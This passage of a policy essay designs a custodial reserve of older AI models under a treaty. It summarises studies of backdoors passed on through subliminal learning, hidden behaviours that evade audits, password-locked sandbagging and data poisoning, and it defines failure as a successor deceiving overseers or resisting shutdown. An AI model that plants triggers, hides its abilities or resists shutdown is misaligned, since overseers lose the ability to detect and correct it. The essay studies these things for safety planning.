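Cloud and colleagues found this when both models came from the same base model, but not when GPT-4.1 taught a Qwen model from a different company. Their explanation is that two copies of one network respond similarly to training, so a student that learns to imitate its teacher's numbers becomes more like the teacher in other respects too.

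In later experiments, models passed on more harmful traits than a fondness for cats. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) used teachers and students from the same base model. They trained one teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. This is a simple backdoor, a hidden trigger that switches on a planted behaviour. A student trained only on that teacher's number lists answered in French for 23.5 per cent of prompts with women's names and for none with men's. In another experiment, they steered a teacher to cheat at a computer chess game that it could not win honestly. Students trained on its numbers tried to cheat in 58.3 per cent of games, compared with 10.9 per cent for the model without this training. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports that misalignment can also pass to a student in weaker form, even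 after another AI model has filtered out the misaligned answers.

Researchers disagree about how robust subliminal learning is. Nief and colleagues found that the effect disappeared when they trained all the student model's weights instead of using LoRA, which trains only a small add-on and needs less computing power. The effect also depended on the wording around the question. One student picked wolves 50.4 per cent of the time under the instructions it had seen in training, but only about 13 per cent of the time with no instructions, against 8.9 per cent before training. They conclude that subliminal learning is an unreliable way to transmit behaviour. This is somewhat reassuring, but an examiner could easily miss a trait that appears only under particular instructions.

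Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found transfer when they trained all of a small model's weights. They also found it between models that differed in starting weights, training data, size and architecture, though the effect was usually much weaker. Among students that beat every comparison student, the median rise in the chance of naming the teacher's favourite animal was 35.3 percentage points when teacher and student were the same model, 0.8 points when starting weights and data order both differed, and 2.5 points when architectures differed.

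In a second method, the student learned from the probabilities the teacher gave each possible next word, not from finished text. Preferences passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. In a separate comparison, pairs that shared a model had no consistent advantage. Tang and colleagues tested only small models and harmless preferences, so the size of the effect in frontier systems is unknown. But the second method resembles one that companies increasingly use to train new models from old ones.

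If the successor to A and B learned from the output of their last separate models, a fault in those models could have passed into it, and restoring them would bring back the source of the fault. The treaty's drafters could easily reduce this risk at the start by requiring the successor's designers to list every model whose output they use for training, and by reserving at least one capable model that is not on the list. The reserved model and the successor would still share methods and much of their original data, but the successor would not have learned from the reserved model's output, which is the most direct way to inherit a trait.

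### Looking for planted behaviour

A might also deliberately plant a hidden behaviour in its deposit. To test how well investigators can find such behaviours, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models for *AuditBench*, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They trained the models not to confess, then had an AI investigator question each model and make ten guesses about what was wrong with it.

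With ordinary conversation alone, the investigator made a correct guess in 35.5 per cent of its attempts. The best additional tool, which used another model to write many varied openings for the suspect model to continue, raised this to 58.0 per cent. Tools that examined the inside of the network did worse than the best questioning tools. On the hardest group of models, the average across tools was 22.2 per cent. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, which is much weaker than the best models of late 2026, and stronger investigators would probably do better. Human teams also did better in an earlier exercise on a single case, where three out of four found a hidden objective. But the hidden behaviours were narrow additions to an existing model, which may be easier to find than a loyalty that a state had trained in from the beginning.

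A depositor could also hand over a model made to hide how capable it is. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues had one team prepare five models, two of which were made to do badly on certain tests unless the input contained a password. A second team had 160 working hours to identify those two. It classified only one of the five models correctly and wrongly flagged all three normal ones. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it classified two correctly. Training on a single correct example restored the full ability of both altered models, but it sometimes improved the normal ones too, so it is more useful for recovering hidden ability than for proving that someone hid it.

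Simple backdoors are easier to catch. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) announced research towards a practical scanner. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner caught 36 of 41 models with a trigger that produced one fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The scanner may miss triggers that depend on context, and the largest model it examined had 14 billion parameters, less than one per cent of the size assumed above.

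B could therefore reasonably refuse to run A's last model even after it had passed every test, which is another reason to deposit an older model that both powers know.

### What to check, and who should check it

A custodian can still verify a good deal about a deposit. Several of the checks below come from Banerjee and Aarne's recommendations for protecting models from tampering, but the division of work between the parties is a suggestion.

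1. Is the file the right one? The depositor, the other power and the custodian each compute a hash of it, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. This works well for a retired model, whose weights no longer change. The hash should also cover the software and the model's standing instructions, because a tampered instruction could contain the trigger for a backdoor.
2. Where did the model come from? The depositor supplies records of its training data, its base model and every other model whose output went into it. The custodian's own specialists inspect them under secrecy rules.
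3. Is it related to the successor in some way that nobody has declared? The custodian gives both systems the same several thousand questions and compares their wrong answers. Kim and colleagues found a Google model and one from a company called Writer that agreed on 99.87 per cent of the questions both got wrong, although they knew of no public link between the two.
4. Does it have planted behaviour? The other power's engineers look for it, alongside testers from countries outside the race.
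5. Can it do what the depositor claims? The custodian's staff test it, train a spare copy on a few correct examples, test it again and destroy the copy.
6. Who accepts it? The custodian and both powers approve the deposit separately. The custodian then writes it to storage that nobody can overwrite and keeps copies in several places.

The fourth check needs the most care. B's engineers have the strongest motive to find a loyalty that A has planted, but they also have a motive to invent one, or to learn how A's model works while they look. So they should work in the custodian's building, on its machines, and take nothing away. The custodian should base its decision on the evidence they produce, but should not give them a veto at this stage.

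An honest depositor can fail these checks too. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of up to 13 billion parameters. An outsider could have put such documents on the web years before A collected its training data.

Nobody should use the successor, or any AI tool built from it, to run the checks. A misaligned successor would have an interest in the result. Even an aligned AI judge is biased. Kim and colleagues found that AI judges scored weaker models too highly, partly because they accepted wrong answers that they would have given too. The simplest rule is to finish the checks before the successor goes into service. If a model that passes is ever released, people should still monitor what it does and limit what it can access.

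### How quickly a stored model falls behind

A stored model keeps its abilities, but other people learn to build equally capable models with less compute. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that the compute needed to train a model to a given level of ability has been falling about sixfold a year. They used results from 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale of ability. They then used three families of Meta's Llama models to work out how much ability increases with compute, and attributed the rest of the improvement to better methods.

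If the trend continued, the compute needed after *t* years would be 1/6^t of the original amount. For a model frozen for two years, this is 1/36, so a rival that once needed 100,000 chips to train an equivalent model in a given time could do it with fewer than 2,800. By the third year, when B asks for a release in the running example, the figure would be 1/216, or fewer than 500 chips. The estimate is very uncertain, ranging from no gain to a fiftyfold gain a year, and it applies only to the compute needed to train a model, not to run one.

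Rival models would come from countries outside the settlement, companies, or a secret programme inside A or B. How far the stored model falls behind them, and behind the successor, depends on what the settlement allows. On Ho and colleagues' scale, the best models improved by about 0.55 points a year, roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. With no limit on progress, a model stored for two years would therefore be about twice that far behind. A successor that improved its own methods could widen the gap much faster.

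A cap on training compute would slow this but not stop it. Better methods alone account for about 0.3 points a year, so the stored model would still be about one step behind after two years. If the settlement also froze the successor's abilities and effectively stopped research into better methods, the stored model would not fall further behind. But research needs far less equipment than a large training run, so it is harder to police. Under any of these rules, the model's information would go out of date, because it would not include new drugs, new laws or changes to the power grid since the day it was frozen.

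Drafters should therefore decide what the reserve must be able to do. An old model may be able to keep hospitals and water supplies running for many years if the equipment doesn't change too much. If A and B expect the reserve to defend them against the newest AI systems, it could be obsolete within two years. The treaty would then have to provide for new models or state that the reserve offers no such protection.

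### Chips, software and test runs

Hardware wears out while it runs. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites IBM as reporting hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 per cent a month in its AI clusters, with many failures needing repair by the manufacturer. If each failure disabled a different machine and nobody repaired any, between a fifth and almost half of the machines would be out of action after a year. *GATE* (2025) cites a study of the American supercomputer Titan, which ran from 2012 to 2019. Its 18,688 graphics chips lasted 2.8 years on average before failing, though replacements fitted in 2017 did better.

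*Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, 2025) studied two and a half years of errors in a newer cluster and projected that larger systems would need 5 to 20 per cent spare capacity to cover failures. At that rate, the 32,000 chips in the earlier example would need 1,600 to 6,400 spares.

A reserve would run much less than these clusters. If wear depended only on running time, a site that ran its chips for one week each quarter would lose a little over 2 per cent of them a year at Titan's rate. But when equipment sits idle, batteries die, coolant leaks, and connectors corrode, and nobody notices until the machines have to start.

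A model file is useless without the program that loads it, the drivers that control the chips and an operating system that supports both, and a later version of any of these may not work with the rest. Security certificates expire, and some commercial programs stop working if they can't contact the company that sold them. The custodian should store a complete working set of software with the hardware it was tested on, remove anything that depends on an outside company, and keep instructions that a new employee could follow without AI assistance.

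Only a test run will show whether all this works. Four times a year, staff could start part of the site, check the hashes, load the model and test it on a fixed set of questions, comparing its answers with those it gave when it was deposited. They should do this with no outside connection, and rotate the machines so that each one runs at least once a year. Once a year, a few hospitals and grid operators should also work from the reserve for a day to check whether their equipment still works with it and whether their staff remember how to switch to it.

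Every test creates a security risk, because people enter the store and decrypt the model. A full exercise also shows the successor which services could keep running without it. The annual exercise should therefore use the narrow tools where possible and leave the more capable models on the isolated part of the site.

### Refreshing the stock without contaminating it

The custodian will eventually want newer software, models and chips. By then the successor may have written most of the world's code and much of its text, so each replacement could bring the successor's influence into the one place people meant to keep free of it.

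Banerjee and Aarne's report opens with a fictional case that shows the difficulty. In late 2028, AI writes about 95 per cent of new code at the leading American technology companies, and Chinese intelligence has secretly corrupted one of the main coding systems. Researchers discover this nine months later, but nobody can tell which code from those months is safe, so governments and companies have to rewrite years of infrastructure. If the successor proved misaligned, everything it had contributed to the reserve would be suspect in the same way.

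Filtering would not make new training data safe either. Tang and colleagues replaced a biased teacher model's number lists with random numbers that matched only how often the teacher had used each number. Students trained on the random numbers still acquired 40 to 92 per cent of the usual preference in one family of small models, and 5 to 36 per cent in another. Banerjee and Aarne know of no technique that detects data carrying traits this way.

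The custodian could keep two stocks. One would be sealed and never updated, and would contain only models, software and hardware from before the successor went into service. The other would add new versions every year or two, after the same checks as an original deposit, and keep the old ones. In an ordinary outage, operators would use the updated stock because it is more capable and fits current equipment. If they suspected the successor's aims, they would use the sealed stock, even though it could do less. If a settlement capped progress, the sealed stock and a supply of adapters for new equipment might be enough.

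Two stocks cost more than one, and the sealed one can last only as long as it has working chips. The custodian can buy spares before the successor takes over, but they will eventually run out. A and B will then have to accept chips from factories that the successor helps to run, or pay to keep one factory that the successor has no part in running.

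## Choosing a custodian

The custodian in the running example checks the deposits, keeps them usable, and carries out or refuses any release. A treaty could give all three tasks to a single body, but that body could then copy, withhold or release the reserve without anyone being able to stop it.

### The jobs a custodian does

The word "custodian" covers five jobs. The legal owner has title to the hardware and the stored copies of the models, and can go to court over them. The host state supplies land, electricity and police. The operator runs the building day to day. Key holders give or refuse the consent that the reserve's technical locks require. Inspectors check that the others are complying with the treaty.

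The IAEA owns the fuel bank, Kazakhstan hosts it and the Ulba plant operates it. The IAEA and Kazakh regulators both inspect it, so the IAEA is partly inspecting itself. That is tolerable for steel cylinders of uranium, but much less so for AI model files that an insider could copy.

Drafters can put five questions to anyone who wants one of these jobs:

- Is the candidate independent of A and B? The answer depends on who appoints its head, who pays it, and where its staff hope to work next. An engineer on a four-year contract who wants a career at one of A's AI companies is not very independent.
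- Is it competent? It should be able to carry out a full test run without borrowing A's or B's engineers and without help from the successor.
- Could it refuse a powerful state? This depends mostly on what that state could take away from it.
- How exposed is it to the host state's law, including sanctions, emergency powers and laws that a future parliament might pass?
- Would it carry on if a depositor collapsed, or if two governments both claimed to be the depositor?

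No candidate needs to do well on all five for every job.

| Job | What matters most | What matters less |
|---|---|---|
| Legal owner | Surviving a depositor's collapse; immunity from the host's courts | Technical skill |
| Host state | Being able to refuse a powerful state; no alliance with A or B | Technical skill |
| Operator | Technical skill; staff and money beyond A's and B's reach | Authority to decide anything |
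| Key holder | Independence; being able to refuse | Access to the building |
| Inspector | Technical skill; independence from the operator | Neutrality, if A and B both send inspectors |

### Seeds and smallpox

An AI reserve would have to hold deposits without giving its host control over them, as the Svalbard Global Seed Vault already does. Norway opened the vault inside an Arctic mountain in 2008 and owns the building. Gene banks around the world send it sealed boxes of spare seed, but each depositor keeps ownership of its seeds, and nobody else may withdraw them.

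ICARDA, an international centre for research on farming in dry regions, kept its main seed collection near Aleppo in Syria. After the civil war cut its staff off from the collection, ICARDA withdrew about 38,000 of its spare samples from the vault in 2015 and more in 2017 and 2019. It grew them in Lebanon and Morocco, and began sending fresh seed back to the vault in 2017.

The circumstances were unusually favourable, though. Norway had no quarrel with ICARDA and no particular use for its seeds, and no other government objected to the withdrawal. It was also clear who spoke for the depositor, because the boxes belonged to an international centre that had moved its staff abroad, not to the Syrian state.

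The smallpox virus is a closer match in one respect, because it is dangerous and two rival powers hold it. After the World Health Organization (WHO) declared the disease eradicated in 1980, laboratories destroyed their samples or gave them up until, by the mid-1980s, the only declared stocks were at the Centers for Disease Control in Atlanta and an institute in Moscow. Russia moved its stock to Vector, a laboratory in Siberia, in 1994. WHO teams inspect both sites, and a WHO committee reviews research on the virus.

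The American and Russian stocks of smallpox virus have survived the collapse of the Soviet Union and periods of very bad relations between the two countries, and no known outbreak has come from either. But each country houses, runs and controls access to its own stock, so the WHO cannot remove any of the virus. In 1996 the WHO's member states recommended that both countries destroy their stocks by the end of June 1999. They postponed the date in 1999 and have kept postponing it since.

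The arrangement has also been weak at detecting what the holders do. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet biological weapons programme, said after moving to the United States that the programme had developed smallpox as a weapon while Moscow was one of the two official custodians. In 2014, workers found forgotten vials of smallpox from the 1950s in a cold room in Maryland, although the United States believed all its samples were in Atlanta. Inspectors of an AI reserve would have a harder time than the WHO, because a copy of a model can be hidden without special storage facilities.

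### Russian assets at Euroclear

Euroclear is a company in Brussels that holds securities for banks and governments, and until 2022 the Russian central bank was one of its large customers. After Russia invaded Ukraine, the European Union banned transactions with the central bank, so Euroclear could no longer return the bank's assets. *Interest earnings on frozen Russian assets decreased last year* (The Brussels Times, 2026) puts the Russian assets immobilised at the time at about €300 billion, more than €180 billion of them at Euroclear. The amount at Euroclear had reached €204 billion by the end of September 2026, according to *Euroclear в 2026 году получил 3,6 млрд евро процентных доходов* (Мамаев, 2026), a report for the Russian state broadcaster's news site.

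Russia still owns these assets but cannot use them, and the EU takes most of the profit that Euroclear earns by holding them. Euroclear's *Results for the first half year ended 30 June 2026* (2026) records about €6.6 billion paid to the EU so far. In late 2025, EU leaders considered using the assets themselves to back a loan to Ukraine. The Belgian prime minister, Bart De Wever, strongly opposed this. The leaders decided to borrow €90 billion on the markets instead. Euroclear welcomed that decision in its *Results for the year ending 31 December 2025* (2026).

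The EU first froze Russia's money, then took the income from it, and came close to using the principal as well. Each step followed EU law. The strongest resistance to using the principal came from the government of Belgium, the host country, which feared it would have to pay if Russia ever won its money back. A reserve treaty could use the same motive by making the host liable for a very large sum if it interferes with the reserve.

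Russia has responded in its own courts. On 15 May 2026 a Moscow court upheld the central bank's claim against Euroclear for 18.2 trillion roubles, or about $231 billion, and Euroclear lost its appeal on 16 July. The award is more than twenty times Euroclear's capital of about €9.2 billion. Euroclear does not recognise the court's jurisdiction, and the rating agency Fitch considers the risk to the company remote over the next twelve to eighteen months. However, the court allowed immediate enforcement, and *Euroclear Sues Russian Central Bank in Belgian Court* (The Moscow Times, 2026) reports concern that Russia could try to seize the company's assets outside Europe.

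Euroclear sued Russia's central bank in Brussels in June, arguing that only Belgian courts may rule on the matter. In September the central bank challenged the EU regulation that stops it from recovering €200 billion, according to *Russian Central Bank Challenges EU Regulation Blocking $230Bln Claim Against Euroclear* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. Neither case has a final ruling yet.

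Sanctions and Russian countermeasures cost Euroclear €146 million in direct expenses in the first half of 2026 alone, although it had done nothing wrong as a bookkeeper. If the custodian of an AI reserve had offices and bank accounts in both A and B, either power could punish it for a decision that favoured the other. The custodian should keep its money outside both, and as far as possible its staff's pensions and families too.

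### Venezuelan gold at the Bank of England

The Bank of England has withheld about 31 tonnes of Venezuelan gold since early 2019. Britain and dozens of other countries had decided that President Nicolás Maduro's re-election was rigged and backed the opposition leader, Juan Guaidó. Each man appointed people to run Venezuela's central bank, and both groups claimed the right to give instructions about the gold. In December 2021 the UK Supreme Court held that British courts must accept their own government's decision about whom it recognises as a foreign head of state, so the government's statement recognising Guaidó largely settled who could instruct the Bank of England.

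The gold is still in London, although American forces captured Maduro in January 2026 and Delcy Rodríguez became acting president. After earthquakes in June killed thousands of people, she wrote to King Charles to ask for the gold (Lopez, 2026, *Venezuela Asks Britain for $1.95bn of Gold Buried Under London*). In September the *Financial Times* reported that her government and the opposition were close to agreeing to move the gold to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. Her government would gain legal control and could borrow against the gold, but could not sell it straight away.

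The Bank of England replied that it could not act until a British court ruled on who had authority over the account, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Venezuela seeks to transfer disputed UK gold reserves to New York*. On 28 October Rodríguez publicly demanded the gold again (Jamaica Observer, *Venezuelan leader demands Bank of England return gold*, 2026). She has since told her foreign ministry and attorney general to start proceedings, according to a report for Venezuelan state radio (De La Cruz, *Venezuela demands to the Bank of England the return of gold reserves*, 2026).

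The British Foreign Office correctly says that it is not a party to the case and that the courts and the Bank of England are independent of government. This has not helped Venezuela, because even an honest, independent custodian needs to know whose instructions to follow, and in London that depended on the host government's foreign policy.

Venezuela's gold gained value during the delay. *Venezuela Gold Doubles in Value in London* (Martinez, 2026) puts it at roughly $4 billion, about twice a British court's 2022 valuation. But an AI model locked up for seven years would be nearly worthless compared with newer systems.

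A treaty can avoid part of this problem by naming the users of the reserve as well as the depositors. If B's government fell during the emergency and two groups claimed to have replaced it, the custodian could still let the hospitals, water companies and grid operators listed in the treaty use the narrow tools, without deciding who governs B. Someone would still have to decide who could ask for B's more powerful models. The safest default is probably that nobody can until A, the custodian and the countries outside the race agree on a successor government, even though this gives A a say in who governs B.

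### Iran's share of Eurodif

In 1975 Iran took an indirect 10 per cent stake in Eurodif, a multinational company building an enrichment plant in France, and lent about $1 billion for its construction. The stake entitled Iran to a tenth of the plant's output. After the 1979 revolution, Iran's new government cancelled much of the country's nuclear programme and stopped paying. When it later asked for uranium, France refused to deliver any.

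France and Iran argued until 1991. France repaid the loan with interest, about $1.6 billion in total, and Iran kept its shares without a right to the product. Iran had stopped its own payments, so it is arguable who broke the bargain first. But Iranian officials have cited the episode ever since as a reason to enrich uranium at home, and a government that a foreign custodian had once refused might well reason the same way about AI.

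Iran was a part owner with no role as host, operator or key holder. Its ownership eventually brought it money, which would be little use to B during an emergency.

### What made the difference

Euroclear and the Bank of England have kept Russia's assets and Venezuela's gold safe, but they have not handed them back, because the governments with authority over them took sides in disputes involving the depositors. France similarly withheld Eurodif's uranium from Iran. These governments used regulations, court rulings or contract law, and did not need to send soldiers.

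Custody is more reliable than the famous disputes suggest. The German central bank brought home 674 tonnes of gold from New York and Paris between 2013 and 2017 without a similar dispute. But Germany was an ally of both hosts, just as ICARDA was on good terms with Norway. The record suggests that custody is reliable only when the host has no stake in the outcome.

This is awkward for an AI reserve, because a request for release is itself likely to be a dispute between A and B, and H trades with both. The immunities in the fuel bank's host agreement are meant to prevent this kind of interference and are worth copying, but a parliament that promises them can break its promise. It would be safer if a release required nothing from H's government except that its police stay at the gate.

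### Kazakhstan's offer to take Iran's uranium

Kazakhstan, which hosts the fuel bank, is willing to take Iran's stockpile of uranium enriched close to weapons grade if the United States and Iran reach a deal, according to the IAEA's Director General, Rafael Grossi. That would be a much harder job than hosting the fuel bank. Grossi described the offer to the *Financial Times* after meeting President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev in Astana on 26 May 2026, Dawn reported. The IAEA had estimated the stockpile at about 440 kilograms, enriched to 60 per cent, just before Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025.

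Kazakhstan has good credentials. It gave up the nuclear weapons it inherited from the Soviet Union, and it hosted two rounds of talks between Iran and six world powers in 2013. But the Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan Offers the IAEA a Practical Option on Iran* (2026) stresses that Kazakhstan's offer to take Iran's enriched uranium was limited. President Tokayev presented it as a gesture of good faith that depended on international agreements being in place first. The fuel bank could not have taken the material because its legal basis covers only low enriched uranium. Iran's stock would need new legal documents, funding and custody rules, and probably a separate building.

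Drafters of an AI reserve should allow for unplanned deposits like this. If people switch off the successor because they suspect its aims, someone will have to keep its weights as evidence, under guard and offline. A custodian whose mandate covers only the backup models would have no authority to accept the weights.

Negotiators considered Kazakhstan's offer, but Iran's refusal to give up the uranium has so far blocked it. In mid-June, RFE/RL's *Iran's Uranium Stockpile May Put Kazakhstan At The Center* described Kazakhstan as a possible third-party custodian, but Iran had not agreed to part with the uranium. Its position then hardened. On 11 November Mohsen Rezaei, secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, said that Iran regarded the uranium as a national asset and would not agree to its removal, according to APA's *Tehran informs Moscow of decision to keep enriched uranium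 in Iran* (2026).

This is weak evidence about Kazakhstan's merits as a custodian. The uranium is one of the few things Iran has left to bargain with, however trustworthy the custodian is. Iran has given up material before, on better terms. Under its 2015 nuclear agreement, it shipped about 11 tonnes of low enriched uranium to Russia in exchange for sanctions relief and natural uranium, including 60 tonnes from Kazatomprom.

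Iran and the United States may also view Kazakhstan's own history differently. More than thirty years ago, as Chapple recounts in *Project Sapphire*, the United States, with Kazakhstan's agreement, flew roughly 600 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium out of the country. The uranium came from the same Ulba plant that now houses the fuel bank. American officials would find that precedent reassuring, but an Iranian official might well take it as a sign that uranium stored in Kazakhstan could be sent to the United States and never returned.

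A and B would face the same difficulty. Officials in both countries would call their last separate models national assets, with some reason, and each side would worry about depositing first. The treaty should therefore require both to deposit at the same time and specify how each could get its deposit back if the settlement never took effect.

### Iran's complaint against the IAEA

Iran has also come to distrust the IAEA, the most obvious model for a custodian. On 12 June 2025 the agency's Board of Governors voted 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions, to declare that Iran was not complying with its safeguards obligations. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States joined in on 22 June. Iranian officials accused the IAEA and its director general, Rafael Grossi, of bias. They argued that his report to the Board had prepared the way for the strikes, and that he had failed to condemn them.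 Iran's parliament voted to suspend cooperation with the IAEA, and the law took effect on 2 July.

Grossi replied that the agency had reported no proof of a systematic Iranian effort to build a weapon, and that the decision to attack was political and not based on its report. He repeated that nobody should ever attack nuclear facilities. The agency and Iran agreed in Cairo that September on how inspections might resume, but Iran abandoned the agreement in November after the Board passed another resolution against the country. In May 2026 the IAEA was still having trouble verifying the stockpile, according to The Times of Central Asia.

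The IAEA's Statute has different rules for the agency's staff and its Board, which the accusation lumps together. Under Article VII, the Director General and the staff may not seek or receive instructions from outside the agency, and member states promise not to try to influence them. But the Director General works under the control of the Board, which decides most questions by majority vote and consists of governments entitled to pursue their national interests. Even if the staff write a fair report, they cannot control what governments do with it.

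Grossi's answer is convincing on the facts, since governments with their own intelligence services did not need his report to attack. But it does not remove Iran's problem, which is that a state that lets inspectors in gives information to an organisation in which its enemies have votes. Iran responded by shutting out the whole organisation.

There is a strong reason to separate an AI reserve's custodian from the inspectors. Somebody will have to check whether A and B really retired their old systems, and sooner or later that body will accuse one of them of cheating. If it also held the reserve, the accused power would have a strong motive to call it biased and contest its next decision on a release. Under the fuel bank's rules, by contrast, a country can buy only if the IAEA's latest safeguards report is favourable. That makes sense where the main danger is a bomb, but an AI custodian should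 be able to keep a hospital running in a country that inspectors have just criticised.

### Comparing the candidates

The custodian could be an agency modelled on the IAEA, a neutral state, a private institution, such an agency and a neutral state together, or an AI system. The ratings below are judgements informed by the cases above.

| Candidate | Independent of A and B? | Competent? | Could it refuse A? | Exposed to host law? | If B collapses |
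|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| International agency | On paper, though both help fund and govern it | Has to build the skill | Sometimes | Less, thanks to immunities | Carries on |
| Neutral state | Depends on the government of the day | Has to hire | Depends on its trade and defence | Makes the law itself | Carries on, but may have to pick a claimant |
| Private institution | Not if it does business with either | Yes | Rarely | Fully | Carries on if its funding does |
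| A and B jointly | No, but each watches the other | Yes | B can, while it lasts | Each obeys its own law | A is left in control |
| AI system | Nobody can verify it | For routine work | Unknown | Through the people who run it | Carries on |

**An international agency** is the best legal owner. It can outlast any one member, and it has no territory to defend. The IAEA's Statute has some clauses worth borrowing. A member that gives the IAEA nuclear material has no right to have it stored separately or to choose which project uses it. A similar rule for the reserve would stop A from attaching conditions to its deposit. The IAEA must also protect its stores against "forcible seizure", and the Statute's rules on staff expressly cover guards. The drafters in the 1950s evidently thought the agency might employ its own guards, although it relies on Kazakh police at the fuel bank.

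Other clauses of the IAEA Statute would need changing. The ten members most advanced in nuclear technology get seats on the Board, so the same rule in an AI agency would give A and B permanent places on the board supervising the custodian. The budget needs the approval of two-thirds of the members voting, so A's allies could block it if they cast more than a third of the votes. The Statute also requires the IAEA to keep its permanent staff to a minimum, but an AI custodian would need dozens of engineers. They could earn far more in industry, and most people with the right experience would have acquired it in A or B.

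The custodian also needs the nerve to defy a great power. The IAEA has often reported things that Iran did not want reported, but it has never had to release fuel from the bank over a great power's objection. An agency head hoping for a second four-year term from a Board on which both powers sit might find that hard. A single long term would help by removing the need to seek reappointment.

**A neutral state** has police, courts and a steady income, which makes it a natural host. It is a poor choice for owner or key holder, because it would then have legal and technical control of the reserve as well as physical control. Governments also reinterpret neutrality. Switzerland, the standard example, adopted the EU's sanctions against Russia within days of the invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Many people thought this was right, but a depositor relying on Swiss neutrality would not have expected it.

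**Private institutions** are the most competent of the outside candidates, but also the easiest to pressure. A company can hire the engineers it needs and sign a detailed contract, but it must obey the law where it is based, and it can go bankrupt or be bought. A company makes a good operator if the files in the building stay encrypted and it cannot open them. A foundation with an endowment would be somewhat harder to pressure than a company that needs customers.

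**Joint custody by A and B** would be quick to set up, since both already have the staff and buildings. Each would also watch the other closely, which is valuable. But as the smallpox stocks show, two rivals can keep something for decades without being able to agree on what to do with it. If opening the reserve requires both signatures, A can block B when B needs help. If it requires only one, B can take back its old models whenever it likes. A and B are much better suited to inspecting, because each side's inspector can report to its own capital without the other's agreement.

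**An AI custodian** could examine B's evidence in minutes, and nobody could threaten its family or promise it a job. But like a deposited model, it might have hidden loyalties or share faults with the successor. If it were an older system, a misaligned successor might also outwit it.

The stronger objection is that if A and B could check an AI custodian's aims well enough to trust it with the reserve, they could check the successor in the same way and would have much less need of a reserve. Simple software can still help in the building, for example by checking file hashes and detecting opened doors, as long as people make the decisions.

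### A division of the work

In the running example, a new international agency would own the reserve and decide on release. H, a state with no military alliance with either power, would provide the site and police its perimeter, while the agency's own guards would control the inner rooms. A contractor from a third country would run the machines but could not decrypt the models. The seven key holders would come from outside H and mostly from outside the agency, so that neither H nor the agency could open the reserve alone. A separate inspectorate, with staff from A, B and several other countries, would monitor all these parties.

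This costs more than handing everything to one body and creates more places where a release could stall. Settling questions early can cut some of those delays. For instance, the contract with the operator should oblige it to start the machines as soon as it receives a valid order, without first asking H or its own lawyers.

The agency would also need money that A and B could not cut off. They could pay for the first twenty years in advance. The agency would be wise to spread that fund over several countries and currencies, because Russian central bank assets have been frozen at Euroclear and the Bank of England has refused to release Venezuela's gold.

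## Writing the rule for release

The agency that owns the reserve needs a rule its staff can follow while A and B are accusing each other of bad faith. In the running example, B reports that the successor is misleading its overseers, A sees a minor fault, and the custodian has a few days to act. The parties need to agree on what "failure" means before such a dispute begins.

### What counts as failure

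Most existing definitions of AI failure would open the reserve far too often or far too late. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) compared how laws and reports define loss of control and found no agreement. A bill from US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would count any AI system that behaves contrary to its instructions as a loss of control, and the successor might do that several times a day. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) uses the definition in the 2026 International AI Safety Report, under which regaining control must be extremely costly or impossible. The reserve might be useless by then, because it helps only people who can still switch the successor off.

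Stix and colleagues sort events by how much harm they do and how hard they are to stop. A "deviation" does some harm but is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is hard but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent, as in human extinction. A release rule should cover bounded loss of control and its early signs, and leave deviations to the engineers who maintain the successor.

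They also point out that a system can escape control through a plain malfunction, without having bad aims. B should therefore have to show what the successor did, and not why. A treaty might recognise three kinds of failure:

- **Outage.** The successor has stopped supplying a listed service, such as power-grid control, for longer than a set number of hours.
- **Corruption.** The hash of the running weights no longer matches the approved version, and engineers cannot restore it within a day.
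- **Suspected misalignment.** The successor has deceived its overseers, resisted being switched off or gained access that nobody gave it, and two separate teams have reproduced the evidence.

The treaty should also list exclusions, as insurance contracts do. These should include planned maintenance and any outage that the requesting country caused itself.

### Fixed criteria or a vote

An official could decide on release by comparing the facts with fixed criteria, as the IAEA's Director General does for the fuel bank, or the parties could vote. *Designing Trigger Mechanisms for Epidemic and Pandemic Financing and Response* (Madhav, Oppenheim and Stefan, 2025) favours criteria that are simple, transparent, objective, verifiable and agreed in advance. Such criteria effectively settle the decision before the crisis, so it can be made quickly and is harder to influence politically.

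The World Bank tried both methods in one fund, the Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility, which ran from 2016 to 2021. Its insurance window paid out only when an outbreak met fixed criteria. For COVID-19, according to the World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020), these included at least 250 deaths, exponential growth in cases, and a wait of at least twelve weeks from the start of the outbreak. Deaths and case growth counted in any country served by the Bank's two lending arms, but only the poorest of those countries could receive the money. An outside firm reported on 17 April 2020 that COVID-19 had met all the criteria, and the fund had transferred the whole $195.84 million by the end of September. The poorest countries had only 0.62 per cent of the world's reported cases in April, so the money was less late for them than it seems. Twelve weeks would still be too long for a hospital whose systems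 have stopped.

The same fund's cash window needed only a committee's approval, and money followed within days. It paid $61.4 million for two Ebola outbreaks in the Democratic Republic of Congo, for which the insurance window paid nothing. But the committee's only voting members were Australia, Germany and Japan, which had donated the money and stood to receive none of it, whereas A and B would be voting on their own security.

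As with joint custody, requiring both votes would let A block a release, and requiring only one would let B get its old models back by alleging a failure. Madhav and colleagues warn of a related bias, in which officials may become more or less willing to declare an emergency if doing so releases money, especially to their own agency.

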